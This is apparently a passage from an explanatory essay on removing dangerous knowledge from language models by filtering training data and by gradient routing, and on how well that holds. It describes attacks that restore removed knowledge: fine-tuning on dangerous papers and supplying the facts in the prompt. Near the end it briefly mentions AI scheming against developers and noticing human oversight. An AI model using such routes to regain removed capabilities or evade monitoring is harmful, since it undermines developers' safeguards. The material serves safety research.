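All of these experiments start with a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Developers can instead leave unwanted material out of the training data and train a new model. This is expensive, but it produces the result that unlearning methods try to match. If a gap in one subject always does serious damage to a model's other abilities, a model trained this way should be bad at many other things too.

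### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to leave out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they filtered the text as follows:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology, the forget set that accompanies the WMDP test.
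2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. A classifier, trained partly on papers that experts had labelled, scored the rest. The researchers dropped every document above a certain score.
4. They trained a new model on what was left, repeating a little of it so that the model saw as many tokens as one trained on everything.

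In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. They tested the models on WMDP biology questions, once with all the options visible and once with the model rating each answer separately. Guessing scores about 25%.

| Training text | WMDP, options visible | WMDP, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
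| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Filtered with the classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Filtered without the classifier | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each answer separately, and their general scores changed by little more than a point in either direction. They kept more of their score when the question listed the options. Some of that score may reflect test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions. The researchers had already left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain.

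Filtering took at most 0.83% as much computing as training the model, not counting the cost of training again from scratch.

The knowledge also seems to be absent rather than just suppressed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that uses representation rerouting. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the dangerous papers themselves, more than ten times as much as the unlearned models could withstand.

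The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous biology papers with errors, and added these false papers late in training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better at guessing. Because the language model rewrote each paper separately, the errors probably did not form a consistent false world like the ones Slocum and colleagues used.

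Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on MMLU, programming or prose. This removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, but that margin was already small, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much removing extensive knowledge would harm the model's other abilities. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and do not give the cost.

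When they made the filter too aggressive, the model's performance on ordinary chemistry and biology suffered first. Choosing which documents to remove was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help on real ones, and adding it as a second check slightly raised the model's score on dangerous questions, which the filter was meant to lower.

### What happens to neighbouring subjects

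O'Brien and colleagues' claim that filtering did no harm covers only subjects outside biology. Two experiments on removing medicine give a better idea of what is lost in the most closely related subjects.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical tokens instead of whole documents. An article about hydroponic farming could therefore stay in the training text without its sentence about food poisoning. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, using a fraction of the compute needed for training. The researchers then either replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

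With placeholders in place of the filtered text, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams. One filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria. The largest model's biology score fell slightly, but its scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not noticeably change.

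The filtered models could still distinguish medical questions from others. After training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, while refusing few ordinary requests. But probes of the filtered models' internal states had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering seems to have left the models able to recognize medicine as an unfamiliar subject, but not to distinguish its branches.

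*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several ways of removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Its own method filters out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents. The table shows how much each method raised the largest model's prediction loss on correct answers, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed afterwards to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

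| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

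With document filtering, the model lost about a third as much in biology as in medicine, and almost nothing in general subjects. Some loss in biology is unsurprising, because the filter removed a fifth of all the training text and medical articles contain a lot of biology.

Some of the damage to biology was still avoidable, since gradient ascent during training removed more medical knowledge than token filtering did and harmed biology much less. The ordinary training between gradient-ascent steps presumably repaired most of the damage this method usually does.

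The effect of starting gradient ascent early depended on the model's size. In the smaller models, using it from the beginning of training gave a worse trade-off than starting later. In the model with 521 million parameters, an early start harmed biology less than a late one and kept about 85% of the resistance to retraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small network takes longer to develop separate features for medicine, so early gradient ascent damages features that other subjects need. If so, how entangled two subjects are depends on the network's size and stage of training as well as on the subjects themselves.

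The 0.10 million tokens needed to undo document filtering are not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments used different tests. The first measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve partly because the model learns their style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions.

### Giving knowledge a place of its own

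If a subject is filtered out of the training data, nobody can get that knowledge from the model, including vaccine researchers. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced another approach that lets a network learn the subject but controls where it stores that knowledge. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that the text the developer selects changes only one chosen part of the network. The developer can delete that part later.

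Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they calculated all the adjustments but applied only those to the reserved parts.
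3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. On all remaining articles, they trained the whole network normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

The researchers compared selective gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. In the three neighbouring subjects, it did less damage than the strict filter and more than the weak one. General knowledge suffered slightly, about as much as if an ordinary model's training had been cut by 5%. To relearn biology, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model altered with RMU.

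Selective gradient masking could remove biology more thoroughly than the strict filter because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. If a filter keeps such an article, the whole network learns from it. With masking, the reserved parts already specialise in biology, so they learn much of the article's biology.

The researchers measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parts of the network reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

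*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The team trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

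The researchers compared the versions by how much of an ordinary model's training it takes to reach the same prediction loss. In a small trial on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. The figure for GRAM with its deadline module switched off was 61%. Both figures are high because predicting such a story depends mostly on general knowledge of language. Both methods reached at least 95% on the topics they were meant to keep.

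GRAM also came close to filtering on the four specialist subjects. Making five versions by filtering takes five training runs, while GRAM took about as much computing as one ordinary run, though it made the model slightly larger. When the researchers labelled only half the text, GRAM worked much better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM performed only as well as one 60% of the way through.

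These results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap on removed subjects widened as models grew. But the general score averages over web pages, code and papers on many subjects, so a loss in ordinary biology might not show up in it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

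Results from filtering and routing together are the strongest evidence that removing knowledge doesn't have to badly damage a model. Models with a large gap in one subject performed close to normal in most others, with limited losses in the most closely related subjects.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions about dangerous biology from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

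The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage on the forbidden subject and draw the right conclusion from it. This is further evidence that filtering did not badly damage the models. It is also a serious weakness in a safeguard, particularly for an AI that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the facts without the AI.

Circuit breaking, by contrast, made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model on dangerous papers and then put the abstract in the prompt. O'Brien has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve.

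### Working out what was left out

A model may not need anyone to supply the missing facts if it can infer them, much as the AI in the basement example could infer the flood. Barez and colleagues argue that models can combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, so removing the harmful knowledge completely would mean removing some of the harmless pieces too. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, lists such inference as a limit of filtering.

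Filtering the training data is less effective against a more capable model, which is more likely to work out what was removed. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps, ordinary textbooks teach eight of them, and a filter removes all text about the other two. If the two missing steps are independent, a model with a 0.1 probability of working out each one will get both right 1% of the time, while a model with a 0.9 probability will get both right 81% of the time.

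Whether leaving knowledge out works also depends on the kind of fact. Some WMDP questions ask what happened in a particular experiment, such as which mutations appeared when a virus spread between animals. The answer can't be worked out from textbook biology, so a model that never read the result would mostly have to guess. Other questions ask how to overcome a technical difficulty, which a good biologist might work out. Yudkowsky's number 333 is the extreme case, because a model that can multiply could still factorise it even if every document that does so were removed from its training data.

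In experiments so far with GRAM and token filtering, models missing a subject fell further behind unfiltered models on that subject as model size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because larger unfiltered models learn more specialist facts, which general text cannot teach. The widening gap therefore does not necessarily mean that filtered models get worse at inference.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can infer what was left out of its training. The models are very small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text or answered short questions, without giving them time to reason. A direct test would train a strong reasoning model on filtered text, then give it plenty of time to derive the missing steps without a search tool. Researchers would compare it with a model trained on unfiltered text and check that the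 filter had removed the answers.

A model may need only a few fragments to learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents. They suggest that the benefits of filtering could rise with model size and then fall, as very capable models learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed examples. They think filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to reason at length about a forbidden subject gives automatic monitors more to detect.

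Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible to remove one and keep the other. Their experiments used subjects with their own journals or programming language, which makes separation easier.

### Why a way of reasoning is harder to leave out

Facts are easy to filter because they leave recognisable marks in text, such as names. In an extreme version of this approach, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text, so that a model can learn the language without learning facts about them. The method also replaces names in the user's question and restores them in the answer. An inference pattern has no comparable label for a program to find and replace.

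Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic or harmful material. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge.

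The same reasoning applies to inference patterns, though nobody in these experiments tried to filter one out. One such pattern is considering what another person knows, which appears in novels, news reports, legal judgments and letters of complaint. If a developer dropped every psychology paper on the subject, the model would still learn the pattern from the remaining text. Dropping all the text that uses it would leave very little to train on.

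Chen and colleagues propose leaving out documents that describe how an AI might scheme or sabotage its developers' work, and Rathi and Radford mention doing the same with information about how developers test and monitor their models. This could make deception harder by removing facts that would help a deceiver, but it leaves the underlying reasoning intact. In Soares's laboratory story, the developers left rejected instructions out of the AI's training, but the AI still noticed the delays that human review caused.

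Gradient routing has a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer wants a model that can add but cannot work out dates, and sends all text about dates to a removable module. The main network will still learn to add from other text, and may apply that skill to dates after the module is deleted. If the developer instead sends all text that involves addition to the module, deleting the module will also remove the model's ability to work out prices and cooking times.
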